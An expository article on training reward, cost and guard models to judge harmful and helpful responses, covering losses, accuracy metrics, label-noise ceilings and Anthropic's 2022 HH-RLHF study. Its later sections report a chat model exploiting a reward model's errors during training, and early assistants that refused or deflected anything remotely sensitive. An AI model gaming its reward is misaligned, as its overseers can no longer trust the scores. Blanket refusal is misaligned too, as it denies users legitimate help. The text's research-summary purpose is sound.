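# Training classifiers to predict whether model responses are harmful or helpful

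## How the labels, the training and the accuracy scores work

Developers of chat systems train classifiers to predict how people would judge a language model's response. Each classifier takes a user's prompt and a response to it, and returns a label or a number. Developers use this output to reward the chat model during further training, to block harmful responses before a user sees them, or to compare chat models. The classifier is usually a language model itself. Its developers take a model already trained on general text and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of human judgements.

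A harmfulness label records whether a response is safe or unsafe given its prompt, and a helpfulness label records how well the response does what the prompt asked. A reward model gives each response a single score, with higher scores for better responses. A cost model is a reward model for harm that gives unsafe responses positive scores and safe ones negative scores. A guard model labels a prompt or response safe or unsafe and serves as the filter in a chat system.

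### One prompt and two responses

Suppose a user asks how to get onto a neighbour's wireless network without the password. Response A names the software and goes through the steps for recording the network's login traffic and guessing the password from it. Response B declines, explains that breaking into a network is illegal in most countries, and suggests asking the neighbour for guest access or using a phone as a hotspot. Annotators, the people whom developers pay to judge responses, might give these labels:

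| Label | Response A (instructions) | Response B (refusal with alternatives) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe or unsafe | unsafe | safe |
| Helpfulness, 0 to 4 | 4 | 1 |
| More helpful of the two | winner | loser |
| Less harmful of the two | loser | winner |

Response A is both helpful and harmful, because the helpfulness label covers only how well the response does what the user wanted. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a dataset that labels the two attributes separately, gives the example of a request for a way to make methamphetamine, where an accurate, step-by-step answer counts as helpful and also as extremely harmful. If a developer asked only "which response is better?", some annotators would choose A and others B. The data would not show that they agreed on how helpful and harmful each response was but weighted the two attributes differently.

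The harmfulness label depends as much on the prompt as on the response. "Yes, every night" is safe after a question about brushing teeth but unsafe after one about mixing sleeping pills with whisky.

The first two rows of the table hold absolute labels, which apply to one response alone. The other two rows combine the responses into a preference pair, which is two responses to the same prompt with a label for which is better on a stated attribute. This label doesn't show whether the preferred response is good, since that response may be unsafe and only less harmful than the other. A guard model needs absolute labels because it must accept or block a single response. Pairs can capture differences that ratings miss, since annotators who would give two responses the same 3 out of 4 may still consistently prefer one of them.

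Annotation forms often record how strongly an annotator prefers a response as well as which one they prefer. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training with human feedback, Lambert describes an eight-point scale that the AI company Anthropic used in its early work, running from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B with no option for a tie. Lambert also describes five-point scales that allow ties, and notes that almost everyone reduces these grades to a chosen and a rejected response before training. This discards the strength of the preference. If the form has no tie option, an annotator who finds two responses equal has to pick one arbitrarily, and the data doesn't distinguish that choice from any other label.

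### From a language model to a classifier

A pretrained language model has learned from a large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. For each token in its input, the model computes a long list of numbers called the hidden state. The hidden state at the last token depends on the entire input, including both the prompt and the complete response. Normally, a final layer converts the hidden state into a probability for each possible next token.

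To make a classifier, developers replace the final layer with a linear head, which has one weight for each number in the hidden state. The head multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the products to produce a single score. Its weights start out arbitrary, so at first the score carries no information. Developers then run labelled examples through the model in batches. For each batch they compute a loss, a number that grows as the scores depart from the labels, and adjust the weights slightly to lower it. They usually adjust the weights of the whole network, not only those of the head. Finally, they measure accuracy on labelled examples kept out of training.

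Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, built reward models this way from language models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They trained the models to predict the score at the final token, and adding a special token to mark the end of the text sometimes improved the results.

Other developers keep the original final layer and train the model to write a label word, "safe" or "unsafe", after the conversation. The probability of "unsafe" relative to "safe" then serves as the score. Both designs normally score a response only once it is complete, but streaming classifiers give a score at every token so that a system can stop a response midway.

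The usual loss for absolute safe/unsafe labels is binary cross-entropy. Let s be the score. The sigmoid function turns it into a probability q that the response is unsafe:

q = sigmoid(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

With y = 1 for an unsafe label and y = 0 for a safe one, and with natural logarithms, the loss is

−[y log q + (1 − y) log(1 − q)]

If the model gives Response A a score of 1.5, then q, the predicted probability that the response is unsafe, is 0.82. The annotator labeled it "unsafe", so the loss is −log 0.82, or 0.20. If the annotator had mistakenly recorded "safe", the loss would be −log 0.18, or 1.70. Each example changes the score in proportion to the gap between q and the label y (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe). This gap is 0.18 for the correct label and 0.82 for the mistaken one, so a wrong label on a clear case affects the model more than a correct label does. For a helpfulness rating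 from 0 to 4, developers can instead use the squared difference between the predicted and recorded ratings as the loss.

Preference pairs call for a loss on the difference between two scores. It comes from a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, in which the probability that one item beats another is the sigmoid of the difference between their scores. The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labelled winner:

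loss = −log sigmoid(r_win − r_lose)

Suppose a helpfulness reward model gives Response A a score of 1.2 and Response B a score of 0.4. If A is the labelled winner, the difference is 0.8, the sigmoid converts this to a probability of 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. If B is the labelled winner, the difference is −0.8, the probability is 0.31, and the loss is 1.17. Training on the pair raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, with smaller changes as the winner's lead grows.

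Bradley-Terry training determines only the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt, so adding 100 to both scores would change nothing. This means no particular score marks where "good" begins. A cost model needs absolute labels as well as pairs because its zero is supposed to separate safe responses from unsafe ones.

The boundary between the two kinds of training is not strict. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that predicting each example's label would be more natural for right-or-wrong labels, but they wanted one architecture for everything. They turned each labeled example into a pair, with the text followed by the correct label word as the winner and the same text followed by the incorrect word as the loser.

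### Accuracy, F1, calibration and kappa

The standard measure for reward models is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the model scores the labelled winner higher, by any margin. Random guessing gets 50%.

Guard models need different measures, because unsafe responses may be rare and because the two kinds of mistake have different costs. Take a test set of 1,000 responses, of which annotators labelled 200 unsafe. A guard model flags 215 responses, and 172 of those carry the unsafe label. Its precision is the share of flagged responses that are unsafe, 172 out of 215, or 0.80. Its recall is the share of unsafe responses that it flags, 172 out of 200, or 0.86. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

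F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.83 here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a model cannot reach a high F1 through recall alone. The 757 safe responses that the model correctly left unflagged count towards accuracy, which is 93%, but not towards F1. A model that never flagged anything would still be 80% accurate on this test while catching no unsafe responses.

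Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected from two raters who used each label at their usual rates but without looking at the items, then

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

In the example, p_o is 0.929 and p_e is 0.671, which gives a kappa of 0.78 between the guard model and the labels. Kappa more often measures agreement between two annotators. If they choose the same winner in 63% of pairs, and each side wins about half the time, p_e is 0.5 and kappa is only 0.26.

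Calibration measures how closely a reward model's probabilities match how often its predictions are right. Among all the pairs where a well-calibrated model gives the response it scores higher a 69% chance of winning, that response wins about 69% of the time. The usual summary is expected calibration error. To compute it, the evaluator sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight. If the model is right on only 600 of 1,000 pairs with confidence near 0.69, that bin has a gap of about 0.09. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), a comparison of preference datasets, notes a problem with applying this to reward models. If the evaluator uses the probability of the labelled winner as the confidence, every prediction above 0.5 is correct by definition. The confidence has to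 be the probability of whichever response the model scores higher.

A model with a pairwise accuracy of 70% cannot be ranked against one with an F1 of 0.83, partly because F1 has no fixed chance level. In the larger release of BeaverTails, 55.36% of the safety labels are "unsafe", so a guard model that flagged every response would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.55 and an F1 of 0.71, but a kappa of zero.

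F1 also changes with the share of unsafe responses in the test set, even when the model stays the same. The guard model in the example flags 86% of unsafe responses and about 5% of safe ones. If those rates hold on a test where half the responses are unsafe, F1 rises to 0.90. On a test where 5% are unsafe, it falls to 0.60, because there are so many safe responses that false alarms outnumber correct flags. Pairwise accuracy does not depend on a base rate, but it depends heavily on how similar the two responses are. Both responses in a pair often come from the same chat model answering the same prompt, so they can be much alike, while a guard test may include responses as different as detailed instructions for a crime and a polite refusal.

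Pairwise accuracy and F1 also cannot be converted into each other, even on identical responses with perfect labels. Suppose a cost model scores the unsafe and safe responses to one prompt at 3 and 2, and those to another prompt at −1 and −2. It ranks both pairs correctly, so its pairwise accuracy is 100%. But the safe response to the first prompt scores above the unsafe response to the second, so no single threshold separates unsafe responses from safe ones, and the best achievable F1 is 0.80.

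### The noise ceiling

All these measures treat the recorded labels as correct, but some labels are wrong. Label noise means labels that differ from those careful judges would give if they applied the stated definition. It limits the accuracy that even an ideal classifier can be expected to reach when scored against the recorded labels, and this limit is called the noise ceiling.

Inter-annotator agreement, the rate at which two people give the same item the same label, makes it possible to estimate this ceiling. Assume that each pair of responses has a majority view, the choice that most of a large pool of annotators would make. Assume also that every annotator matches the majority view with the same probability p, at least one half, and that one annotator's departures from it are independent of another's. Two annotators then agree either because both match the majority view or because both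 depart from it, as there are only two options. The agreement rate is

a = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

Anthropic's researchers and its hired annotators agreed 63% of the time in 2022, so a = 0.63. Then 2a − 1 is 0.26, its square root is 0.51, and p is 0.755. A classifier that always gave the majority view would match a single annotator's label 75.5% of the time. Under these assumptions, no classifier could use the text to do better, because the remaining labels depart from the majority view at random. Other projects had higher agreement. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* cites 73% for general instructions and 76% for summaries, which would make the maximum accuracies 84% and 86%.

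A classifier can agree with people more than they agree with each other, although many believe it cannot. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) tested this in simulations. Two simulated annotators labelled items at random, with probabilities that depended on one variable. A simple classifier trained on 1,000 of their labels reached an average F1 of 0.67 against the annotators, who reached 0.58 against each other. When two noisy annotators are compared, both contribute errors, while a classifier that has averaged out the noise in training contributes few of its own. This advantage can shrink or vanish when the annotators' choices depend on something the classifier cannot observe.

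The same reasoning lets us estimate from measured accuracy how often the classifier matches the majority view. If it matches with probability m, its measured accuracy is mp + (1 − m)(1 − p). With p at 0.755, a measured accuracy of 70% gives an m of 89%. *TripScore* (2025), a benchmark for travel plans written by language models, makes this correction for labels with three options, where two annotators who both depart from the majority view may still disagree with each other. Its model agreed with a human label 60.3% of the time, or 68.9% after the correction.

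*TripScore* also checks its assumptions by comparing how often they imply three annotators should all agree (59.4% of items) with how often they did (59.0%). This comparison can't test the assumptions when annotators choose between two responses. At least two of the three votes must agree, so the rate of agreement between pairs of annotators determines the rate of unanimity, whatever the pattern of errors. At least four votes per item are needed to test whether p is the same everywhere.

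### When some items are harder than others

Annotators almost certainly make more mistakes on some pairs of responses than on others, since two responses may differ by a factual error or only by a comma. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) models this with simulated annotators, whose chance of choosing the better response is the sigmoid of the quality gap. They are right 95% of the time at a gap of 3, but only 62% of the time at a gap of 0.5.

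If p now varies from item to item between 0.5 and 1, we can define d = 2p − 1, which is 0 when annotators split evenly and 1 when they are unanimous. Agreement on an item is (1 + d²)/2, and the best possible accuracy on it is (1 + d)/2. The ceiling for the whole test is (1 + the average of d)/2, but the agreement rate gives only the average of d². *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) defines the ceiling the same way for any number of categories, as the average over items of the share of annotators who choose the most popular label.

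The ceiling is at least a, because d lies between 0 and 1 and so d² is never larger than d. The ceiling is at most (1 + √(2a − 1))/2, because the average of d can never exceed the square root of the average of d². With 63% agreement, the ceiling is between 63% and 75.5%.

The upper end of the range requires every item to be equally hard. The lower end assumes the model in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2009), in which annotators always agree on easy items and guess at random on hard ones. With balanced labels, kappa then estimates the share of easy items, so a kappa of 0.26 means that 26% of pairs are easy and 74% are hard. An ideal classifier gets all of the easy pairs and half of the hard ones right, for an accuracy of 63%. Between these extremes, annotators might split nine to one on about 41% of pairs and evenly on the rest. They would still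 agree 63% of the time, but an ideal classifier's accuracy would be 66%.

So 75.5% is the highest accuracy ceiling that 63% agreement allows, and the true ceiling depends on the mix of items. A reward model at 70% could be well below that ceiling, or it could be above it, in which case something is wrong with the test.

More votes on each item would narrow the range. Small panels also introduce a bias, because the observed majority share on an item tends to exceed the true one. If five people voted by tossing coins, the average majority share would be 69%, and with three people it would be 75%. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset in which five raters compared pairs of AI-generated graphic designs, reported an average majority share of 0.741 and estimated that an ideal predictor would score 0.026 higher. Part of the 0.741 comes from the size of the panel, so neither number is a reliable measure of the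 highest possible accuracy. Inoshita studied the same problem in a set of emotion labels with about 3.4 annotators per text. For seven emotion categories, the estimated share of unavoidable errors ran from 26% to 39% depending on the statistical method, so the same classifier could appear far from its ceiling under one method and already at it under another.

### Scoring against a majority vote

The ceiling also depends on what the evaluator uses as the right answer. Many test sets take the majority of three votes. If each annotator matches the majority view with probability p, at least two out of three do so with probability

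p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For p = 0.755 this is 0.85, so the ceiling rises from 75.5% to about 85% with no change in the annotators, the responses or the classifier. Some evaluators go further and keep only items on which two annotators agree. The table gives the ceilings for a pool with 63% agreement at the two extremes of item difficulty.

| Reference label | All items equally hard | 26% easy items, 74% coin tosses |
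|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 75.5% | 63% |
| Majority of three | 85% | 63% |
| Majority of five | 90% | 63% |
| Only items where two annotators agree | 90% | 71% |

When the pool of annotators is evenly split on an item, collecting more votes doesn't make the majority label more reliable, because the result is still random. Keeping only the items annotators agree on also helps less than one might hope, because annotators who guess can agree by chance. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman worked through a case with 1,000 items, 900 agreements and a kappa of 0.8, which most researchers would accept as good data. At 95% confidence, up to 125 of the 900 agreements, or about 14%, could still be coincidences between guesses.

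### What breaks the assumptions

The derivation holds only if the annotators' errors are independent. Annotators who can see an earlier label, or who consult the same chatbot, agree more often than they would if they judged alone. If the second annotator copies the first on a fifth of the items, agreement rises from 63% to 70%, and the formula gives a ceiling of 82% even though the true ceiling is still 75.5%.

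Shared bias is harder to notice. If most annotators prefer the longer response whatever it contains, they agree with one another, and a classifier that learns to count words agrees with them, so agreement and measured accuracy are both high. The ceiling still limits how well a classifier can predict these annotators, but it now has little to do with helpfulness. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) gives a looser bound for cases where independence is doubtful. It compares annotators with a true label that nobody observes, and assumes only that an annotator is at least as likely to be right when another annotator is right. The average annotator's accuracy is then at most about the square root of the agreement rate, or 79% when agreement is 63%. If the whole pool shares a strong bias, the actual accuracy can be well below that.

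The formula also assumes that classes are balanced and that errors are equally likely in both directions. Preference pairs are balanced if the evaluator shuffles the order of the responses, but safety labels often are not. If two annotators each mark a random 10% of responses unsafe without reading them, they agree 82% of the time with a kappa of zero, and the formula gives a ceiling of 90%. A classifier that always answers "safe" reaches that ceiling against either annotator but finds no unsafe responses. A ceiling on accuracy therefore cannot serve as a ceiling on F1. Skewed labels can also inflate a trained classifier's score. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman cite earlier simulations in which annotators overused one category, and a classifier that also overused it scored higher against their labels than against the true ones.

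An accuracy ceiling measured with one group of annotators does not apply to another group. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examined comparisons that two crowdworkers and two screened experts had each judged. On 2,885 of them, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, but the experts and the crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 9.2% of those. A classifier that matched the crowdworkers perfectly would still pick the response the experts rejected on that 9.2%.

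Finally, "noise" may be the wrong word for much of the disagreement. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that one forced choice per annotator is not enough to tell. An even split would result if everybody were guessing, if two camps held firm and opposite opinions, or if everybody considered the responses equal but could not record a tie. A classifier that is not given the annotator's identity has the same accuracy ceiling in all three cases. One that is given it can have a much higher ceiling when the camps are real, because each person's choice is then predictable.

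Having the same annotators label the same pairs twice separates stable opinions from guesses. With 63% agreement, two annotators disagree on 37% of pairs. If an annotator who didn't remember their first answers changed 20% of them the second time, the remaining 17 points would come from lasting differences between people. To handle ties, the form also needs an option to choose neither response.

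## Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness and harmlessness models

The 63% agreement figure comes from a project at Anthropic. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected separate preference pairs for helpfulness and harmlessness, trained reward models of seven sizes on them, and used the models' scores as rewards to train a chat assistant. They released the data, now known as HH-RLHF, and researchers still use it. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) trains 54 new reward models on it, partly because it keeps the helpfulness and harmlessness pairs separate.

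### How the crowdworkers chose

Crowdworkers held open-ended written conversations with chat models, most of which had 52 billion parameters. At each turn, workers saw two responses, and the conversation continued from the one they picked. In the helpfulness task, they asked for help with anything that could be done in text and picked the more helpful and honest response. In the red-teaming task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as toxic language or help with planning a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful response. The reward model was trained to score the less harmful response higher in these pairs. A typical conversation produced about four pairs of responses.

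Bai and colleagues did not define "helpful" or "harmful" and let workers interpret the words "as they see fit". They told workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and workers often preferred responses containing links that didn't work. The researchers selected workers for the sophistication and variety of their conversations and did not measure whether their judgments agreed with anyone else's. When the researchers made this selection, about 20 workers had produced roughly 80% of the data, so a model trained on it learns the habits of a small group.

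*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) classifies this approach as treating annotators' judgments as evidence about what is helpful or harmful, so an annotator who disagrees with an Anthropic researcher has not necessarily made a mistake. The alternative is to treat annotators as extensions of the designers, applying a definition the designers have already settled.

Bai and colleagues dropped every pair in which the worker recorded the weakest grade of preference, and gave the rest equal weight. This removed many near-ties from both the training and the test data. They collected the pairs in three tranches:

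| Tranche | Source of the responses | Helpfulness pairs | Red-teaming pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | a language model trained to behave as if it had a helpful-assistant prompt | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | the same kind of model, with a reward model picking the best of several drafts, usually 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | chat models trained on reward-model scores and replaced about once a week for five weeks | 22,000 | none |

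Most of the experiments used the static dataset, which combined the base and rejection-sampling tranches. The researchers normally trained on 95% of it and tested on the rest.

### Seven models and three phases of training

The reward models had 13 million, 42 million, 197 million, 810 million, 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. The researchers started each one from a pretrained language model and gave it "preference model pre-training" on public data that already contains judgements of quality: Stack Exchange, Reddit, and Wikipedia edits that other editors had quickly reverted as vandalism. They then fine-tuned it on the crowdworkers' pairs. Each phase went through its data once, so the accuracy partway through fine-tuning is roughly the accuracy a smaller dataset would have given.

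The middle phase exists because human comparisons are expensive. Askell and colleagues had found that this phase made large models considerably more accurate when only 500 or 5,000 pairs were available for fine-tuning, and that it worked better with good-or-bad labels than with full rankings. They suggested that training on rankings gives a model strong preferences that fine-tuning must then undo, while training on good-or-bad labels teaches it useful features without fixing its preferences.

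### What more parameters and more data buy

For models trained only on helpfulness pairs, Bai and colleagues fitted this formula:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / (8 × 10⁴))

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training pairs. The 0.72 is the predicted accuracy of a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 80,000 pairs. That model would be about twice the size of the largest one Bai and colleagues trained. The formula adds a fixed amount each time P or D grows tenfold, but that amount depends on the base of the logarithm, which they do not state.

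| | Natural logarithm | Base-10 logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the parameters | +1.6 points | +0.7 points |
| Ten times the data | +3.5 points | +1.5 points |
| 13 million parameters, 80,000 pairs | 65.7% | 69.3% |
| 52 billion parameters, 80,000 pairs | 71.5% | 71.8% |

The logarithm is probably natural. Elsewhere in the same paper, Bai and colleagues give log 64 as about 4.2, which is its natural logarithm. A natural logarithm also better fits later work on the same dataset. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* reports that reward models needed 10% to 25% of the data to pass 95% of their full accuracy. The formula predicts that a model with 72% accuracy would fall to that level with 9% of its data if the logarithm is natural, or with 0.4% if it is base 10. The comparison is rough, because the later models had between 350 million and 7 billion parameters and trained on both halves of the dataset.

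On either reading, multiplying the data by ten raises accuracy about twice as much as multiplying the parameters by ten, and neither raises it much. With natural logarithms, going from 72% to 80% would take either about 200 times as many pairs (17 million) or a model about 90,000 times as large. Extrapolating that far is unrealistic, since errors in the labels might stop the improvement well before 80%.

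The formula has other limits. It implies that doubling the data helps small and large models equally, but *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* found that larger models gained less. Bai and colleagues saw less regular trends when they mixed helpfulness and red-teaming pairs. On a separate dataset of summaries, the curves changed abruptly somewhere between 200 million and 13 billion parameters, perhaps because a 6-billion-parameter model had written the summaries.

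A much newer language model has not scored higher on this data. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on about 160,000 of the released pairs and measured 68.5% accuracy on test pairs from both halves. This was part of an audit that also found errors in the test labels.

### How close the models came to the noise ceiling

To check the labels, Anthropic's researchers judged about 320 pairs from the static test set and compared their choices with those of the crowdworkers and a reward model. The researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time. The reward model agreed most often with the crowdworkers, whose choices it had learned to predict. The largest reward model also agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did.

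That last result is plausible, since training can average out individual errors. But with 320 pairs, the 95% margin of error on an agreement rate is about 5 points either way, so a slight difference could be chance. Bai and colleagues also suspected the sample was poor, because the model's accuracy on it was several points lower than on the full test set.

If two crowdworkers agreed with each other 63% of the time, the noise ceiling would lie between 63% and 75.5%, and a helpfulness model at about 72% would have little left to gain. The sampling margin alone would move the upper figure to anywhere from 70% to 80%. The larger problem is that the 63% is agreement between two different groups. Suppose crowdworkers match the majority view of their own pool with probability p_c, and researchers match that same view with probability p_r. If every pair is equally hard and the errors are independent,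 the agreement rate is

a = p_c p_r + (1 − p_c)(1 − p_r)

Many combinations give 63%. For example, both groups could match the view 75.5% of the time, or crowdworkers could match it 85% of the time and researchers 69%. The ceiling for predicting crowdworkers' labels is p_c, so it would be 75.5% in the first case and 85% in the second. A model that is right 72% of the time implies a ceiling of at least about 72%, but these figures don't set an upper limit. The models could therefore be a few points below their ceiling or more than ten points below it.

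Two crowdworkers judging the same pairs would settle this, but only the worker holding the conversation labeled each pair. New annotators are an imperfect substitute. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) recruited 50 people online, who agreed with the dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time. If the original workers matched their own majority view at least 72% of the time, the same formula implies that the new annotators matched it at most 64% of the time. The new annotators may have been careless or had different standards. They were also judging conversations someone else started, without knowing what that person wanted.

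### High accuracy on a separate test, with confident errors

The reward models did much better on the HHH (helpful, honest, harmless) evaluation, choosing the intended response 86% of the time. Askell and colleagues had written the evaluation's roughly 200 comparisons themselves, about 50 for each of the three attributes and 50 for other behaviour. Bai and colleagues cite an average human score of 75% on the same test, measured by the team behind another language model.

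The researchers wrote each HHH comparison to have a better and a worse answer, whereas most of the crowdworkers' pairs came from closely related chat models. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* found that the two responses in the crowdworkers' pairs were far more alike than those in UltraFeedback, another widely used preference dataset. The models' higher score on the HHH comparisons (86%, compared with about 72% on the crowdworkers' pairs) therefore does not mean that they judged those comparisons more skilfully.

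The reward models were confidently wrong on three of the HHH comparisons. In each, the better response admits ignorance and the worse one is thorough, well written and misleading. In the most extreme case, a user asks how US presidential elections work. One response apologises for not knowing and suggests a web search. The models strongly preferred the other, which claims to have done a search and explains the Electoral College at length, but wrongly gives the total number of electors as 270, the number needed to win.

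Bai and colleagues point out that researchers wrote the misleading answer by hand, while the reward models had trained only on text from language models. The training labels may also have contributed to the error, since workers who rarely checked facts would tend to favor an answer that looked complete. If so, more labels from the same workers would reinforce the error, and the ordinary test set would not reveal it, because those workers labeled it too.

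### Why accuracy falls when both responses are good

Reward models trained only on helpfulness pairs were very well calibrated. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness pairs were slightly underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their scores implied.

A well-calibrated model is less accurate when two responses have similar scores, as two good responses tend to. Bai and colleagues tested this by keeping only pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, and accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. Besides the smaller gaps between scores, they offer two explanations: telling sophisticated responses apart may take more ability, and the training data contains few excellent responses to learn from.

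Accuracy declined similarly across the tranches. A reward model trained on all the data was 74% accurate on the base tranche, 70% on the rejection-sampling tranche and 67% on the online tranche, whose responses it scored highest on average. A calibrated model would be 74% accurate if the two responses in every pair scored 1.05 points apart, and 67% accurate if they scored 0.71 points apart.

Part of the drop from 74% to 70% may instead come from a change of task. Nearly half of the base tranche is red-teaming data, which the other tranches almost entirely lack, so the tasks differ if the 74% covers both helpfulness and harmlessness. This difference cannot explain the further drop to 67%, but a shortage of examples could explain some of it, since the online tranche is less than half the size of the rejection-sampling tranche. Annotators may also have disagreed more about the better responses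 in the online tranche, but the agreement check did not test this because its 320 pairs came only from the two earlier tranches.

The decline matters because training a chat model on reward scores pushes its responses towards the top of the range. The researchers trained a separate reward model on each half of the static data, then used one to train a chat model and the other only to monitor it. The two gave similar scores for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used for training gave increasingly higher scores than the other, which suggests that the chat model had begun to exploit that reward model's errors. Larger reward models were less prone to this. The online tranche was an attempt to fix the problem by collecting labels on high-scoring responses, where the reward models were least accurate.

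### Why one model for both attributes is harder to train

When a request is harmful, a model trained only on helpfulness data gives a higher score to the response that complies, even though that response is labelled as more harmful. A model trained only on red-teaming data learns to favour cautious responses, even to harmless questions.

Bai and colleagues measured this conflict by training models on 42,000 pairs and varying the share of red-teaming pairs from 0% to 100% in 10-point steps. Models trained on one attribute alone had far below 50% accuracy on the other. Accuracy would have been near 50% if the attributes were unrelated, so the lower scores mean the models had learned something relevant to the other attribute but applied it in the wrong direction.

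A single reward model has to score compliance above refusal when a request is ordinary, and refusal above compliance when it is harmful. Lowering the scores of all responses to harmful requests would not achieve this, because the loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the two responses being compared. Bai and colleagues suggest that the models may in effect classify the prompt first and then score the response accordingly, and that larger models do better because they distinguish reasonable requests from harmful ones more reliably.

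Anthropic's researchers tested whether the models' hidden states could be used to tell red-teaming prompts from helpfulness prompts. They recorded the hidden states for helpfulness prompts and measured how far the hidden states for other prompts lay from these. In the best case, in the middle layers of the 52-billion-parameter model, a random red-teaming prompt lay farther away than a random helpfulness prompt about 85% of the time. When they instead trained a simple linear classifier with ten red-teaming examples, the figure rose to 94% for that model and reached 86% for the 13-million-parameter model. Even the smallest model's hidden states therefore distinguished most of the prompts. That model may have had more difficulty using the distinction to reverse its preferences.

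Larger models were also much less sensitive to the mixture. Their accuracy on both attributes stayed near its maximum over a wide range of proportions, while small models gained on one attribute at a clear cost to the other. The researchers found the same pattern when they kept all the data and changed the weight of the harmlessness loss:

total loss = helpfulness loss + λ × harmlessness loss

Bai and colleagues tried λ at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. Average accuracy across helpfulness and harmlessness was higher at 2 or 3 than at 1. The static dataset has about 2.2 times as many helpfulness pairs as red-teaming pairs, so weighting the red-teaming pairs by 2 or 3 roughly balances the two. Raising λ from 1 to 10 increased the error rate on helpfulness by 7.4% in the 13-million-parameter model but by only 1.5% in the 52-billion-parameter one. These are most likely percentage points, because they report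 the same numbers elsewhere as losses of accuracy.

### The argument that refusing makes harmlessness easy

Bai and colleagues argue that harmlessness is easier to learn than helpfulness. Early in the project, their chat models gave the same exaggerated answer to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The models' responses to red-teaming prompts scored near the top of the range found in the harmlessness data, but their scores on helpfulness prompts were unremarkable. The researchers concluded that they had trained the models too much on harmlessness and not enough on helpfulness. A chat model can probably earn a very good harmlessness score just by recognising harmful requests and giving a response like "I can't answer that", but no equally simple response is helpful across thousands of different tasks.

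This argument is about writing responses and applies only partly to judging them. A reward model that detects a harmful request must still identify which of the two responses refuses it. If both refuse or both comply, a preference for refusal doesn't help rank them. The red-teaming data probably includes many pairs in which both comply, because each conversation continued from the more harmful response.

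The ease of the task also depends on how the researchers collected the data. Since workers always picked the worse response, the labels showed mainly what to avoid. After the first turn, the dataset contained little guidance on answering a harmful request well. Bai and colleagues wanted a "hostage negotiator", an assistant that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it. Ranking such answers by quality might be as hard as ranking helpful ones. The researchers also attribute part of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness to having workers pick the worse response, though they expect some of it to remain under any method.

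Anthropic's researchers recommended that other developers have workers choose the better response in red-teaming conversations too. In their own early attempts at this, workers who were trying to provoke harmful behaviour sometimes found it confusing to pick the least harmful response at the same time, which often led to errors in the data.

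## What audits and label-flipping tests found in preference data

Anthropic's red-teaming pairs record which of two responses a crowdworker found more harmful, but not whether the other was harmless. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* by reading about 4,200 of the responses judged less harmful, a random tenth of the total.

### Rereading the winning responses

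The team read 400 conversations to draw up three categories, then sorted the larger sample themselves.

| Category | What the winning response does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | declines for safety reasons, or explains the harm and offers advice | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful | gives nonsense, repeats the question, misunderstands it or asks for more information | 44.5% |
| Harmful | answers the harmful request or expresses a harmful opinion about a minority group | 43.7% |

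Disagreement between readers matters more than sampling error, which is at most about 1.5 percentage points on these shares. Most responses got only one label, but the team labelled 400 a second time and reached a kappa of 0.50. Given how often they used each category, that kappa means two readers agreed about 70% of the time. In one disputed case, the response included a wish that Black Lives Matter would be "less confrontational", which one reader called harmful and another acceptable.

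The totals barely changed between the two rounds, from 184 to 183 unhelpful responses and from 162 to 170 harmful ones. (The second round's counts add up to 413, so at least one is wrong.) The overall shares are therefore more dependable than any single label, although comparing the readers' labels would not reveal a standard they all shared.

The categories also fit some conversations badly. A few red-teaming prompts were harmless, such as a question about whether time flows only forward. A response counts as "acceptable" only if it refuses or explains the harm, so a good ordinary answer to that question has no obvious category, and the 11.8% figure may be a little low.

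Chehbouni and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, to predict their labels. It correctly classified 81% of harmful responses, 79% of unhelpful ones and 52% of acceptable ones. Its overall accuracy, weighted by the size of each category, was about 77%, higher than the 70% agreement between two readers. The figure for acceptable responses is uncertain because the test set had only about 50 of them.

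### When a correct comparison is a wrong safety label

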